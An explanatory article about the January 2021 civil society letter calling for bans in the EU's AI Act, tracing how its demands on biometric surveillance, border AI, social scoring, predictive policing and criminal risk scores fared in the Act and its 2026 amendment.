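# The January 2021 civil society letter on red lines for the EU's AI law

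## The letter of January 2021 and the law it addressed

On 12 January 2021, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based association of civil and human rights organisations, and 61 other organisations sent an open letter to the European Commission. The Commission, which drafts the European Union's laws, was preparing a general law on artificial intelligence (AI). The signatories wanted the law to contain red lines, meaning uses of AI that it would ban rather than allow under conditions. They singled out five uses: biometric mass surveillance, AI in border and migration control, social scoring and AI that decides access to benefits, predictive policing, and risk assessment in criminal justice. The Commission published its draft in April 2021, and after three years of negotiation it became the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689.

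The full text, EDRi's *Civil society call for the introduction of red lines* (2021), is addressed to six members of the Commission: Margrethe Vestager (digital policy), Věra Jourová (values and transparency), Thierry Breton (internal market), Helena Dalli (equality), Didier Reynders (justice) and Ylva Johansson (home affairs). The signatories expected the Commission's digital department, DG CONNECT, to produce the draft law in the first quarter of 2021. They also wrote to the other commissioners, presumably because their portfolios covered policing, migration and discrimination.

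Fourteen of the signatories were EDRi members, among them Access Now, the Chaos Computer Club, Privacy International and Poland's Panoptykon Foundation. The other 47 included Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the European Network Against Racism, the European Disability Forum, the Roma organisation Fundación Secretariado Gitano, the Greek Forum of Migrants, the European Evangelical Alliance and two trade unions, UNI europa and the App Drivers and Couriers Union. EDRi's *Civil society calls for AI red lines* (2021) lists three more that joined after publication: the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, the Central Council of German Sinti and Roma, and the campaign group WeMoveEU. Many of these groups work with the people who, according to the letter, bear most of the harm, and do not work on technology at all.

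### What the signatories asked for

The letter starts from two existing sources of legal duties, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights. These require governments and EU institutions to ensure that new technology does not unduly restrict privacy, data protection, free expression and assembly, non-discrimination or dignity. The signatories held that AI threatens those rights whether governments or companies use it. They wanted strong enforcement of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, along with human rights impact assessments, transparent software and datasets open to public scrutiny. They also wanted the new law itself to specify which uses of AI are lawful because, as they argued in their passage on biometrics, general principles leave police, national authorities and companies a wide margin of exception and discretion that an explicit ban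 would remove.

The word "unduly" matters because EU law lets governments limit most Charter rights where the limit is necessary and proportionate. A risk to rights therefore supports safeguards but does not by itself support a ban. To justify a ban, one must also claim that no safeguard could make the use proportionate. The signatories made that claim about biometric mass surveillance and asked for a ban. They made nearly the same claim about collecting personal data to predict reoffending but asked only for "legal limits", without giving a reason for the difference.

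The signatories also argued that clear legal limits would give AI developers and car manufacturers regulatory certainty and a level playing field.

The signatories first listed seven broader issues for the law to address. Some of these do not reappear among the five uses, notably inferences about people's most sensitive characteristics and, "crucially", the manipulation or control of human behaviour. The signatories called the five uses "non-exhaustive" examples and wrote that all five "must be prohibited or legally restricted", without specifying there which should be prohibited and which restricted. The treatment they asked for differs by use, and for some uses it also differs between the detailed passage and the closing list of demands.

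| Use | Demand in the detailed passage | Demand in the closing list |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric mass surveillance | "explicit ban" | "explicit ban" |
| AI in border and migration control | "ban or moratorium", until independent assessment | "legal restrictions or legislative red-lines" |
| Social scoring and access to benefits | "legally restrict" | "legal restrictions or legislative red-lines" |
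| Predictive policing | "legally prohibit" | "legal restrictions or legislative red-lines" |
| Risk assessment in criminal justice | "legal limits" | "legal restrictions or legislative red-lines" |

Only biometric mass surveillance has a ban in both columns. Campaigners use the term for the indiscriminate or arbitrarily targeted use of biometrics in publicly accessible places. Even here, it is unclear how broad a ban the signatories wanted. They asked for a ban on indiscriminate or arbitrarily targeted uses that can lead to mass surveillance, which suggests that a properly targeted use might stay lawful. But a few lines earlier they had written that any biometric surveillance in a public place is by definition mass and indiscriminate, which would mean banning all of it.

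On predictive policing, the closing list is weaker than the detailed passage, which calls on the Commission to prohibit systems that forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them. The closing list allows restrictions as an alternative to red lines, so a law that only put conditions on these systems would satisfy the list but not the detailed passage.

The signatories objected to lie detection at borders, voice analysis meant to catch deception in English tests, and profiling and facial recognition in migration procedures, including deportation. But they would have accepted a moratorium lasting until independent assessors had determined whether the technology complies with international human rights standards.

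In the passage on benefits, the signatories cited SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, and Poland's profiling of unemployed people. They asked the law to restrict uses that "unduly infringe" access to social rights. Social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or characteristics and treating them worse as a result, appears in the passage's heading and once more in a remark about workers and students, but the signatories never explicitly asked for a ban on it.

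The closing list has three demands. Besides the biometric ban and the restrictions or red lines for the other uses, the signatories asked the EU to include marginalised and affected communities in developing its AI law and policy.

### From the White Paper to the proposal

By the time of the letter, the debate had been running for almost a year. In February 2020 the Commission had published a White Paper on AI, which, according to eucrim's *Plans to Regulate AI Technology Enabling Biometric Mass Surveillance under Fire*, laid the basis for a public consultation. EDRi responded in June 2020 with *Recommendations for a Fundamental Rights-based Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, a position paper by its policy adviser Sarah Chander. The paper drew on a consultation with 28 organisations and already had a separate heading for "impermissible" uses (Chander 2020). EDRi was also coordinating Reclaim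 Your Face, a campaign for a ban on biometric mass surveillance. Statewatch's *Artificial intelligence* links the campaign to a European Citizens' Initiative on the same subject, a formal petition that the Commission must consider if it gathers more than a million signatures. The Commission had just accepted the initiative, and signing was to open in February 2021.

On 8 March 2021, 116 Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) took up the call in a letter to the Commission's leaders. EDRi's *116 MEPs agree* (2021) presents their letter as support for EDRi's own and names five organisers from several parties: Brando Benifei, Marcel Kolaja, Kateřina Konečná, Miapetra Kumpula-Natri and Alexandra Geese. According to Digital Watch's *MEPs call on the European Commission to prioritise human rights*, the MEPs wanted binding rules to cover more than high-risk applications. They also wanted the law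 to include "the possibility to ban or prohibit" applications incompatible with fundamental rights, a much weaker request than the civil society letter's call for five specific limits.

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, replied to the MEPs on 29 March. According to a later letter to her from EDRi (2021), she assured them that all high-risk AI would face mandatory rules and that applications incompatible with fundamental rights would face even stronger measures. Three days after her reply, a coalition of 56 organisations wrote to Reynders, the justice commissioner. EDRi (2021) described this letter as building on the one from January, and its three demands were much the same.

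On 13 April a draft of the law leaked. Bloomberg's *EU Poised to Set AI Rules That Would Ban Surveillance, Scoring* (2021) reported planned bans on mass surveillance and on ranking social behaviour, with fines of up to 4% of a company's global revenue. Article 4 of the draft contained four bans:

- AI that "manipulates human behaviour, opinions or decisions" to a person's detriment, in the wording quoted in EPIC's *Draft EU AI Regulation Would Ban Social Scoring, Limit 'High-Risk' Uses* (2021);
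- AI that exploits information or predictions about a person or group in order to target their vulnerabilities;
- indiscriminate surveillance, "when applied in a generalised manner to all persons without differentiation", as quoted in Business Recorder's *EU wants to ban use of AI for surveillance*;
- general-purpose social scoring.

A second paragraph of the same article exempted public authorities, and others acting for them, when they used the forbidden practices to safeguard public security. The ban on mass surveillance would therefore have applied mainly to commercial users, as the account of the text in Science|Business' *EU considers sweeping new AI rules, with fines if companies don’t comply* shows.

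EDRi and 14 of its members objected to the draft in a text published in EDRi's *Civil society calls for stronger protections for fundamental rights* (2021) on 20 April. They welcomed the inclusion of bans but argued that an exception as broad as "public security" undermines the principle of a prohibition and may end up legitimising the prohibited practices. They also feared that two other articles could legalise biometric mass surveillance on conditions that member states would easily meet. They objected that the bans left out predictive policing, risk assessment in criminal justice, biometric mass surveillance, AI at borders and in migration control, and the recognition of sensitive characteristics. The January letter had asked only for "legal limits" on risk assessment in criminal justice, but they now wanted it banned.

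The Commission published its proposal, COM(2021) 206, the next day. It again had four bans, which the Commission official Kilian Gross later set out for national governments. Gross (2021), in *AI Act proposal*, listed them as follows:

- subliminal techniques that distort a person's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, physical or psychological harm;
- exploiting the vulnerabilities of a specific group, due to age or disability, with the same kind of distortion and harm;
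- social scoring by public authorities or on their behalf;
- real-time remote biometric identification by law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces, that is, identifying people at a distance while cameras are filming them, with three exceptions.

The list of bans was narrower than in the leaked draft, but it no longer had a blanket exception for public security. The ban on manipulation now required a subliminal technique and physical or psychological harm, rather than just detriment to a person. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities protected only children, older people and people with disabilities. A ban on one police use of biometrics replaced the general ban on indiscriminate surveillance, whose removal GRC World Forums noted at the time. Gross considered the bans on manipulation, exploitation and social scoring absolute. The bans on scoring and biometric identification now applied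 mainly to public authorities, which the leaked draft had largely exempted.

Chander (2021), writing on the news site Euronews, called the proposal "a mixed bag". It took a stronger stance on fundamental rights than many had expected, despite lobbying by governments and industry, but Chander thought the exceptions to the biometric ban left ample room for surveillance.

The letter may have influenced the published text, but the Commission was apparently considering red lines before the letter was sent. EDRi objected to the public security exception, and the published text did not have it. The January letter put biometric surveillance first among its demands, and the Commission added a ban aimed at live face recognition by the police. However, the leaked draft, which EDRi dated to January 2021, already contained bans on manipulation, surveillance and scoring. The Commission is unlikely to have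 drafted these in response to a letter sent on the 12th of that month. EDRi had also told prospective signatories, in a call for signatures reposted on the link-sharing site Seenthis, that the Commission had indicated it was "still considering regulatory red lines in some form".

By April the Commission had also heard from 116 MEPs, a citizens' initiative and the respondents to its own consultation. Answering MEPs who had written to her about the leaked document, von der Leyen (2021) stated on 10 May that it did "not reflect our final position". If so, some of the changes may have been under way before anyone outside complained. Neither text banned predictive policing, although a ban was among the demands in the January letter's detailed passage. At most, one can reasonably say that the letter was part of the pressure that strengthened the biometric ban and removed the broad exception, but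 nothing in the record shows that it was decisive.

### Prohibited practices and high-risk systems

The proposal sorted AI by risk, and most of the later argument about the letter's demands concerns the difference between prohibited practices and high-risk systems. Article 5 bans the prohibited practices, in some cases with exceptions. High-risk systems are legal if they meet requirements such as those for data quality, documentation and human oversight before they reach the market. eucrim's *Commission Proposes Artificial Intelligence Act* gives migration, asylum and border control and the administration of justice as examples of high-risk areas. Lower-risk systems such as chatbots have only transparency duties, and the proposal set no requirements for systems such as spam filters.

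Whether a high-risk classification meets the letter's demands therefore depends on the use. Requirements on data and oversight are a form of legal restriction, which the signatories sought for benefits and for risk tools in criminal justice. The requirements fall short of the prohibition they sought for predictive policing and the moratorium they sought at the border, which would have kept systems out of use until someone independent had checked them against human rights standards.

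On 7 September 2021, Gross explained why the Commission had not banned more in a presentation to the Council working party of member states' officials examining the proposal. He said the bans were there to "set redlines", the campaigners' own term, but were "deliberately narrow to remain proportionate and not hinder innovation". They were also meant to complement existing law on data protection, consumer protection and discrimination, which would still apply to practices that Article 5 did not cover.

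The bans are narrow because a practice must meet every element of the Commission's definition. The ban on manipulation applies only if the system uses a technique that people cannot consciously perceive, somebody intends to materially distort their behaviour, and the distortion causes or is likely to cause physical or psychological harm. Gross's example was a video game whose interface reacts to players in real time and keeps them playing until they lose sleep and become anxious. A system that covertly talked people into bad purchases and caused them only financial loss would lack the last element, so Article 5 would not cover it, though consumer law might.

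The proposal set fines of up to €30 million or 6% of a company's annual turnover for practices that met every element of a ban, but it let each member state decide whether its public authorities could be fined. It gave the people affected no explicit right to complain, although Gross thought they could rely on the bans directly in court.

Both sides appealed to legal certainty. The signatories thought it favoured clear, broad bans, because general principles leave room for abuse. The Commission thought it called for a short list of closely defined practices, so that companies would know exactly what they must not do. The Commission's version is easier on developers, and it puts the burden on anyone challenging a harmful use to show that it meets every element of the definition.

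### The law's dates, 2021 to 2026

The campaign continued while Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, worked on the text. On 30 November 2021 EDRi and 119 other organisations published a joint statement, *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021). Nine organisations drafted it: EDRi, Access Now, Panoptykon Foundation, AlgorithmWatch, the European Disability Forum, Bits of Freedom, Fair Trials, the migrants' rights network PICUM and the consumer body ANEC. They now wanted full bans on social scoring, on the prediction of future criminal activity, and on profiling and risk assessment in migration, whereas the January letter had accepted restrictions or a moratorium for some of these. Later critics who measure the AI Act against "civil society's demands" often mean this longer list.

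Parliament adopted its negotiating position in June 2023, and negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached a deal that December. The coalition around EDRi published its assessment of the agreed text in April 2024. The EU published the Act in its Official Journal on 12 July 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August. The bans in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025.

The rules for high-risk systems were to follow on 2 August 2026, but did not. European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline from its research service. The EU responded with the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

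Parliament adopted its position on this amendment on 16 June 2026 and the Council adopted its decision on 29 June, according to the Official Journal, which is the authoritative record. Parliament's vote was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The regulation is dated 8 July and was published on 24 July. The research service's timeline gives 29 May as the date both institutions adopted the amendment, but this looks like a mistake, because Parliament's own resolution, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), also gives 16 June.

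The postponement matters a great deal for the uses named in the letter. The European Parliament and Council moved the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include law enforcement and migration, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The rules cover a high-risk system already on the market by the applicable date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A police force or benefits office that buys such a system before December 2027 may therefore run it unchanged for more than two and a half years after the rules begin to apply to new systems.

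The same amendment added two bans to Article 5 that the signatories of 2021 had not asked for. One covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and the other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms. A provider breaks a ban if the system is intended to generate such material, or if that is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A user breaks a ban only by using the system for that purpose.

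Article 112(1) of the Act requires the Commission to assess once a year whether the list of bans needs amending, and the legislators referred to that duty when they extended the list in 2026. The Commission can change the list of high-risk uses in Annex III by delegated act, to which Parliament and the Council may only object, but it cannot add a ban this way. A new ban, including any that the January signatories wanted and did not get, requires a full legislative procedure like the one that produced the 2026 amendment.

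## Biometric surveillance of public places

The signatories argued for a ban partly because the technology processes faces indiscriminately. To find one person in a public place, a system has to process the face of everyone who passes. People who know this may hold back from exercising their rights, which the signatories called a "chilling effect". EDRi and the other signatories therefore concluded that such uses are "neither necessary nor proportionate to the aim sought". They attributed this conclusion to EU data protection law and case law, but cited no particular judgment.

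The conclusion does not follow from the two points alone. Judging proportionality means comparing an intrusion with its aim, and the number of people scanned only shows how large the intrusion is. Gross, presenting the proposal to national officials, gave examples in which the aim is very important. In one, the police want to find a kidnapped child quickly. In another, there are credible signs of a terror attack at a football match, so the police switch on face recognition at strategic places some hours before kick-off. Someone could accept that both scans are indiscriminate and deter some people, and still think them proportionate.

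EDRi answers that such cases do not stay exceptional. Its policy adviser Ella Jakubowska wrote in EDRi's *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023) that police routinely use missing children and counter-terrorism to justify near-permanent surveillance. She cited the EU's data protection supervisor for this but gave no examples. EDRi's position also has practical support, since police can search for a kidnapped child within hours only if the cameras, software and database are already in place. This argument for a strict rule can succeed even if some individual searches would be justified. Its strength depends mostly on whether judges would refuse weak requests, and in 2021 nobody had much evidence on that.

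### The Commission's ban

The proposal's one biometric ban was on the use of real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. *Facial Recognition* (2021), a compilation of the relevant provisions by the research group AI-Regulation.com, shows how much depends on each element:

- **Real-time** means that capture, comparison and identification happen without significant delay. Short delays still count, so that the police cannot escape the ban by waiting a few minutes.
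- **Remote biometric identification** means comparing people at a distance with a database, without knowing beforehand whether the person sought will be there. Unlocking a phone with one's face is therefore outside the ban.
- **Publicly accessible spaces** are physical places open to the public, whoever owns them. Streets, stations, shops and cinemas count, but websites do not.
- **Law enforcement** covers preventing, investigating and prosecuting crime. According to Gross, it does not include national security.
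- **Use** is all that the ban covers. Companies could still develop and sell these systems, whereas the proposal's other three bans also applied to sales.

The police could still use live identification where strictly necessary for one of three purposes. They could search for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children. They could prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack. They could also look for suspects in any of 32 kinds of offence taken from the European arrest warrant, provided that the maximum sentence was at least three years. The 32 include murder and terrorism, but also fraud, product piracy and trafficking in endangered plants. Jakubowska was referring to the plant offence when she objected that the draft would allow cameras on every street to look for smugglers of exotic plants.

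Each use needed prior authorisation from a judge or an independent administrative authority. In urgent cases the police could start without it and apply during or after the use, with no fixed deadline. Each exception applied only in member states that had passed a law allowing it.

Gross illustrated the limits of the ban with three examples. In the first, police compare all the faces in a town square with their database while the cameras are running. The proposal banned this unless an exception applied, and the letter's demand clearly covers it too.

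In the second case, police search selected footage for offenders after an event, as they did after the G20 summit in Hamburg. The proposal did not ban this, because the identification happens after the event. The ban the signatories called for would probably have covered at least large-scale searches of this kind, since they had not distinguished between live and recorded images, and footage of a crowd shows the faces of many people whom nobody suspects.

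The third example is Brøndby IF, a Danish football club that has used live face recognition outside its stadium since July 2019 to spot people banned from its matches. The club agreed to safeguards, including keeping the system off the internet, to get the Danish data protection authority's approval. The proposal did not ban this use either, because the club is not a law enforcement authority. The signatories wanted their ban to bind private entities, but the ambiguity in their demand makes it unclear whether the ban would have stopped Brøndby. The club scans every supporter but looks only for people on a list, which might count as targeted use.

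Gross classed both the Hamburg and the Brøndby uses as high-risk. EDRi's *EU's AI law needs major changes to prevent discrimination and mass surveillance* criticized the same gaps in the ban, which had wide exceptions and did not cover companies, other public bodies such as schools, or retrospective searches, including those that police make with Clearview AI, whose software searches a huge collection of face images.

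### The data protection authorities and Parliament

On 18 June 2021 the EU's data protection authorities called for a broader ban than the Commission had proposed. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. EDPB and EDPS's *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021) called for a general ban on the automated recognition of human features in publicly accessible spaces "in any context", including gait, voice, fingerprints, DNA and keystrokes as well as faces. The opinion did not bind the legislators, but it gave the campaigners support from the bodies responsible for applying EU privacy law.

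It also gave reasons that the letter lacked. The two bodies argued that delaying identification does not reliably make it less intrusive, since people who fear being identified weeks after a protest may still stay away. Nor does the purpose reliably reduce the intrusion, because a private security firm's system threatens privacy in the same way as a police system. Their most important objection was to the exceptions, because they thought the number of potential suspects would almost always be "high enough" to justify running the system continuously. If so, an exception for serious crime could allow permanent scanning in a large city. The proposal's limits on time and place were meant to prevent this, so the objection assumes that those limits would fail in practice.

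Parliament came close to adopting the authorities' position. On 14 June 2023 MEPs rejected an attempt by the centre-right European People's Party to restore three exceptions, for missing people, terrorist attacks and suspects wanted under a European arrest warrant. MEPs voted 335 to 235 for a ban without exceptions, according to *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces* (Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso, 2023). EDRi counted smaller majorities on the biometric provisions, between 38 and 94 votes. Parliament then approved the whole text by 499 to 28.

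The European Parliament deleted the ban's exceptions and the words "for the purpose of law enforcement", which would have made live identification in public places illegal for everyone, including Brøndby. Parliament also banned retrospective identification from footage of public places, unless a judge had authorised it beforehand and it was strictly necessary for a targeted search linked to a specific serious crime that had already taken place. The crime had to be one listed in Article 83(1) of the EU's founding treaty, such as terrorism, human trafficking or organised crime. Ordinary rioting is not on the list, so most of the Hamburg searches would probably have been illegal. EDRi still regretted that Parliament had not banned retrospective identification entirely.

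### The bargain of December 2023

Member states wanted the opposite, and according to EDRi, the Council's position had widened the Commission's exceptions and weakened its safeguards, although Austria and Germany openly disagreed with such wide use. Negotiators reached a deal late on 8 December 2023, after more than 37 hours of talks. They had settled the rules for general-purpose AI first and spent the final day on prohibited practices and national security, where Agence Europe judged that the Council was in the stronger position.

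Parliament gave up its complete ban on live identification and accepted exceptions for the police. It also lost the ban's extension to private companies. In the same package, possibly in return, it kept a ban on building face databases by untargeted scraping and obtained a fundamental rights impact assessment for live police use. Breton, the internal market commissioner, called the result on live identification "a full ban…with only three exceptions". Access Now replied in *What's not in the EU AI Act deal* that a ban with three exceptions is a guidebook on how to use the technology.

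The terms on retrospective identification changed again after the deal. According to Reclaim Your Face's *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance*, the original agreement would have let police use it only to pursue serious cross-border crimes, which the campaign considered a real improvement on existing practice. Governments, reportedly led by France, got this limit removed in the "technical" talks that followed.

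### What the Act allows the police to do

Article 5(1)(h) of the Act keeps the structure of the Commission's ban but tightens the exceptions. The text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, allows searches for missing persons and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. A terrorist threat must be "genuine and present or genuine and foreseeable". For suspects, the offence must now carry a maximum sentence of at least four years under national law, though the suspect need not be likely to receive that long. The list of offences has shrunk from 32 to 16, dropping fraud, corruption and product piracy but keeping environmental crime.

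The procedure is stricter as well. The police must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and register the system before they use it. In urgent cases they can register it later and start without authorisation, but they must apply for authorisation within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete all the data and results. Nobody may make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person based solely on the system's output. The police must also report each use to the market surveillance and data protection authorities, and the Commission must publish annual figures.

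Another new condition is that the police may use live identification only "to confirm the identity of the specifically targeted individual". This fits a search for a kidnapped child, whose face the police know. It fits the football match much less well, because the police may not know who the attacker is. In *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), the legal scholars Alice Giannini and Sarah Tas fear that police will scan for people who are merely "targeted" and not formally suspects. They also expect the rules to differ between countries, because the 16 offences have no common European definition. Italy, for example, has not written the crimes that the International Criminal Court prosecutes into its criminal law, so the exception for those crimes may have no effect there.

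Police in the town square therefore remain subject to a ban with exceptions, though the exceptions are narrower than those of 2021. The Act treats the other two examples much more leniently. Article 5 does not ban Brøndby's system, although the GDPR's restrictions on biometric data still apply to the club. Article 26(10) allows retrospective searches like those in Hamburg. The police need authorisation, but they can request it up to 48 hours after the search and need not show that the search was urgent. Giannini and Tas point out that the police need no authorisation to identify a potential suspect for the first time, which is the main reason to search footage after a riot.

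Article 26(10) forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a criminal proceeding, a threat of a crime or a missing person. Campaigners consider this too weak. *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), a joint analysis by EDRi, Access Now and other groups published by Amnesty International, argues that suspicion of any crime might be enough, and that this would be a lower threshold than existing data protection law sets. Because these are high-risk rules, they will not apply before December 2027, even to new police systems. Until then, data protection law and national law govern retrospective searches.

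Systems that governments develop or use solely for national security are exempt from the whole Act, including the bans, even if a private company runs them. The coalition warned that a government could invoke national security to introduce biometric mass surveillance without any of the Act's safeguards. The word "solely" offers some protection, since a police force that also used the system against ordinary crime should lose the exemption. But security services disclose little about what they use, and the coalition found no clear national procedures for checking whether a claimed threat is genuine. The exemption may well be the largest gap between the letter and the Act, because the signatories asked for a ban that bound "national authorities" without exception.

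### Face scraping and sensitive traits

The Act also contains two biometric bans that the Commission had not proposed. One of them, Article 5(1)(e), bans AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV footage. It applies to companies and public authorities, covers both sale and use, and has no exceptions. The letter did not mention scraping, but collecting the faces of everyone a company can find online is a clear case of the indiscriminate processing that the signatories opposed. The ban also indirectly limits retrospective identification by cutting off a source of reference images. However, its wording covers creating or expanding a database, and it is less clear that it prevents searches of an existing one.

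Article 5(1)(g) deals with biometric categorisation, the sorting of people into groups by their bodily features. The proposal had required only that users inform the people concerned, and had exempted the police from this duty when the law let them use categorisation against crime. Daniel Leufer of Access Now objected that the Commission had put political orientation, which a camera cannot detect, in the same class as visible traits such as hair colour. He called guessing someone's politics from their face a revival of nineteenth-century physiognomy.

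The Act now bans systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race, sexual orientation, sex life, religion, philosophical beliefs, politics or trade union membership. This partly addresses the signatories' concern about inferences from "our most sensitive characteristics", one of the seven broader issues in their letter. The list omits gender and disability, although the EDPB and EDPS had wanted a ban covering gender and every other ground of discrimination in the EU's Charter.

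The ban also has an unclear exception for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". The Reclaim Your Face campaign read this as permission for police to sort people on CCTV by skin colour. Recital 30 of the Act suggests a narrower use, such as sorting images by hair or eye colour. The recital is the better guide to what the legislators intended, but the article's wording could also support the campaign's reading, and only a court can decide which is correct.

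### Did the Act legalise live face recognition?

The coalition's most serious charge is that the Act opens the way to legalising some live uses "for the first time ever in the EU". EDRi's *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance* stated more carefully that no EU country had ever explicitly allowed live face recognition in public. On this view, the Act provided official instructions for a practice whose legality had been doubtful.

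There is a good legal case that the Act restricted live biometric identification by police rather than legalising it. Before the Act, the EU directive on police data already let member states authorise biometric identification where it was strictly necessary and subject to safeguards, with no list of permitted purposes and no four-year threshold. The Act overrides that provision for live identification, so a country can no longer pass a law that goes beyond the three exceptions. The Act does not itself authorise any police force to use live identification. A government that wants live face recognition must still pass a national law, and Article 5(5) lets it adopt stricter rules instead.

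Giannini and Tas take a position between the two. They worry that the Act could be used to get around the police data directive in countries such as Italy and the Netherlands, which had copied the directive's general wording without passing a specific law on biometric data. But they conclude that police can use the exceptions only through national law, which would resolve much of this concern.

The Act reduced what national parliaments may permit, so the coalition's charge is overstated as a statement about legal powers. It is more plausible as a prediction about politics, because a government that wants these powers can now copy the conditions from Article 5 and present the powers as compliant with EU law, which is easier than defending a scheme of its own.

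### Hungary and Italy

Hungary soon provided a test when its parliament, in March 2025, banned assemblies that breach the country's restrictions on showing homosexuality to minors, a measure aimed at Budapest Pride. Parliament also let the police use face recognition to identify people at banned assemblies, who can be fined up to 200,000 forints (about €500) for attending. This is close to what the signatories feared in 2021, since the surveillance targets demonstrators whose only offence is attending.

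Whether the AI Act forbids police from biometrically identifying people at a banned march depends largely on timing. Attending such a march is a minor offence that is not on the Act's list of 16, so the police may not identify marchers live. If they take photographs and search for matches later, Article 5 does not apply, and the marchers must rely on data protection law and their right to assemble. The harm to a marcher is much the same either way, which supports the data protection authorities' argument that delay is a poor measure of how intrusive identification is.

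The Budapest Pride march went ahead on 28 June 2025 despite a police ban and drew a very large crowd. The police later announced they would not pursue participants. The turnout shows that the threat of identification does not always deter people, but not how many stayed at home. Pride also had unusual publicity and the support of Budapest's mayor, which a smaller protest would lack.

Italy had started from a more restrictive position. In 2021 its data protection authority refused to approve SARI Real Time, a live face recognition system that the interior ministry wanted for the police, because no law provided a sufficient basis for it. The authority also warned that the system would shift policing from watching particular people towards watching everyone. That December, parliament temporarily barred local authorities and private companies from installing face recognition cameras in public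 places, and it later extended the moratorium to the end of 2025. The moratorium covered private uses that the AI Act does not ban, but it made an exception for fighting crime, subject in most cases to the data protection authority's approval.

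## Predictive policing and risk scores in criminal justice

The January letter covered three ways that police and the courts use software to estimate what people will do. Some systems forecast where crime will happen, for example by marking the parts of a city where burglaries are most likely, so that the police can patrol there. Others forecast who will offend and give the police a list of names. Courts, prisons and probation services use risk scores, often to estimate whether a defendant or prisoner will reoffend if released. The signatories called the first two uses predictive policing and wanted both prohibited, but they wanted only "legal limits" on risk scores.

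EDRi and the other signatories argued that predictive policing reflects a history of over-policing certain communities. Police record more offences where they patrol more, so a heavily patrolled district looks more criminal than it is. Software trained on those records sends more patrols there, and the additional offences they record go into the data for the next forecast. This feedback loop matters most for offences such as drug possession, which the police mostly discover themselves, and less for burglaries, which victims report.

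The signatories argued that removing race from the data does not solve the problem, because a seemingly neutral factor such as a postcode can stand in for race. They also argued that predictive policing undermines the presumption of innocence by treating individuals as suspicious based on inferences about a wider group. This objection is strong against systems that list names but weak against those that only map areas, because a map does not single out any individual. They objected to risk scores because the tools use large amounts of personal data unrelated to the alleged offence, and because lawyers may be unable to understand how a tool reached its result.

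### A Dutch reoffending score

The Dutch probation service advises prosecutors and judges on suspects and convicted offenders. The state secretary for justice confirmed in a written answer to parliament that its staff have used OxRec, an algorithm that estimates a person's risk of reoffending, since 2018 (Struijs and Van Bruggen, *Vragen van het lid Struijs*, 2026). The algorithm's inputs include the person's income and a score for their neighbourhood. The service used it about 44,000 times a year, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank.

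In February 2026 the Dutch justice inspectorate reported that OxRec, the probation service's algorithm for predicting reoffending, had never worked accurately because it contained swapped formulas. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026) says that about a quarter of recommendations had a wrong risk estimate. If that share held throughout, around 11,000 assessments a year were wrong. The inspectorate also warned that some of the variables could lead to discrimination. According to Security Management's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering*, it wanted the service to fix the faults quickly or suspend the algorithm. The service paused OxRec, although the government maintains that distinguishing people by income and neighbourhood can be lawful under strict conditions. OxRec's neighbourhood score is the kind of input the signatories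 had in mind when they wrote about postcodes.

The swapped formulas, however, had nothing to do with race or over-policing. Routine testing should have caught this ordinary mistake, so the case supports testing and documentation requirements at least as much as it supports a ban. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) had cited a Dutch validation study of OxRec as an example of the opportunities that crime prediction offers, but a study can confirm that a formula works without anyone checking that the software in daily use applies it correctly.

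### How a ban entered the Act

The Commission's April 2021 proposal banned none of the three uses. Its list of high-risk systems included police tools that assess a person's risk of offending or reoffending, and tools that predict offences by profiling people. A crime-prediction map built only from places and times was probably neither banned nor listed as high-risk.

The European Parliament objected to predictive policing in a separate, non-binding resolution, *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police* (2021). MEPs adopted it on 6 October 2021 by 377 votes to 248, according to Parliament's official summary. They held that predictive policing finds correlations but cannot reliably predict what an individual will do, and therefore cannot be "the sole basis for an intervention", which would still allow it as one basis among several. In the same paragraph, they went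 further and opposed any police use of AI to identify likely offenders from past behaviour, group membership, location or similar characteristics, which is close to the letter's demand.

As evidence, MEPs cited the police of New York and of Cambridge, Massachusetts, who had told a visiting delegation that they had dropped predictive policing because it was ineffective and discriminatory. Both departments had turned to community policing, and MEPs added that crime had fallen as a result. Two police departments' accounts cannot establish that the change caused the fall. The claim is also awkward because MEPs criticise software in the same paragraph for being unable to identify causes.

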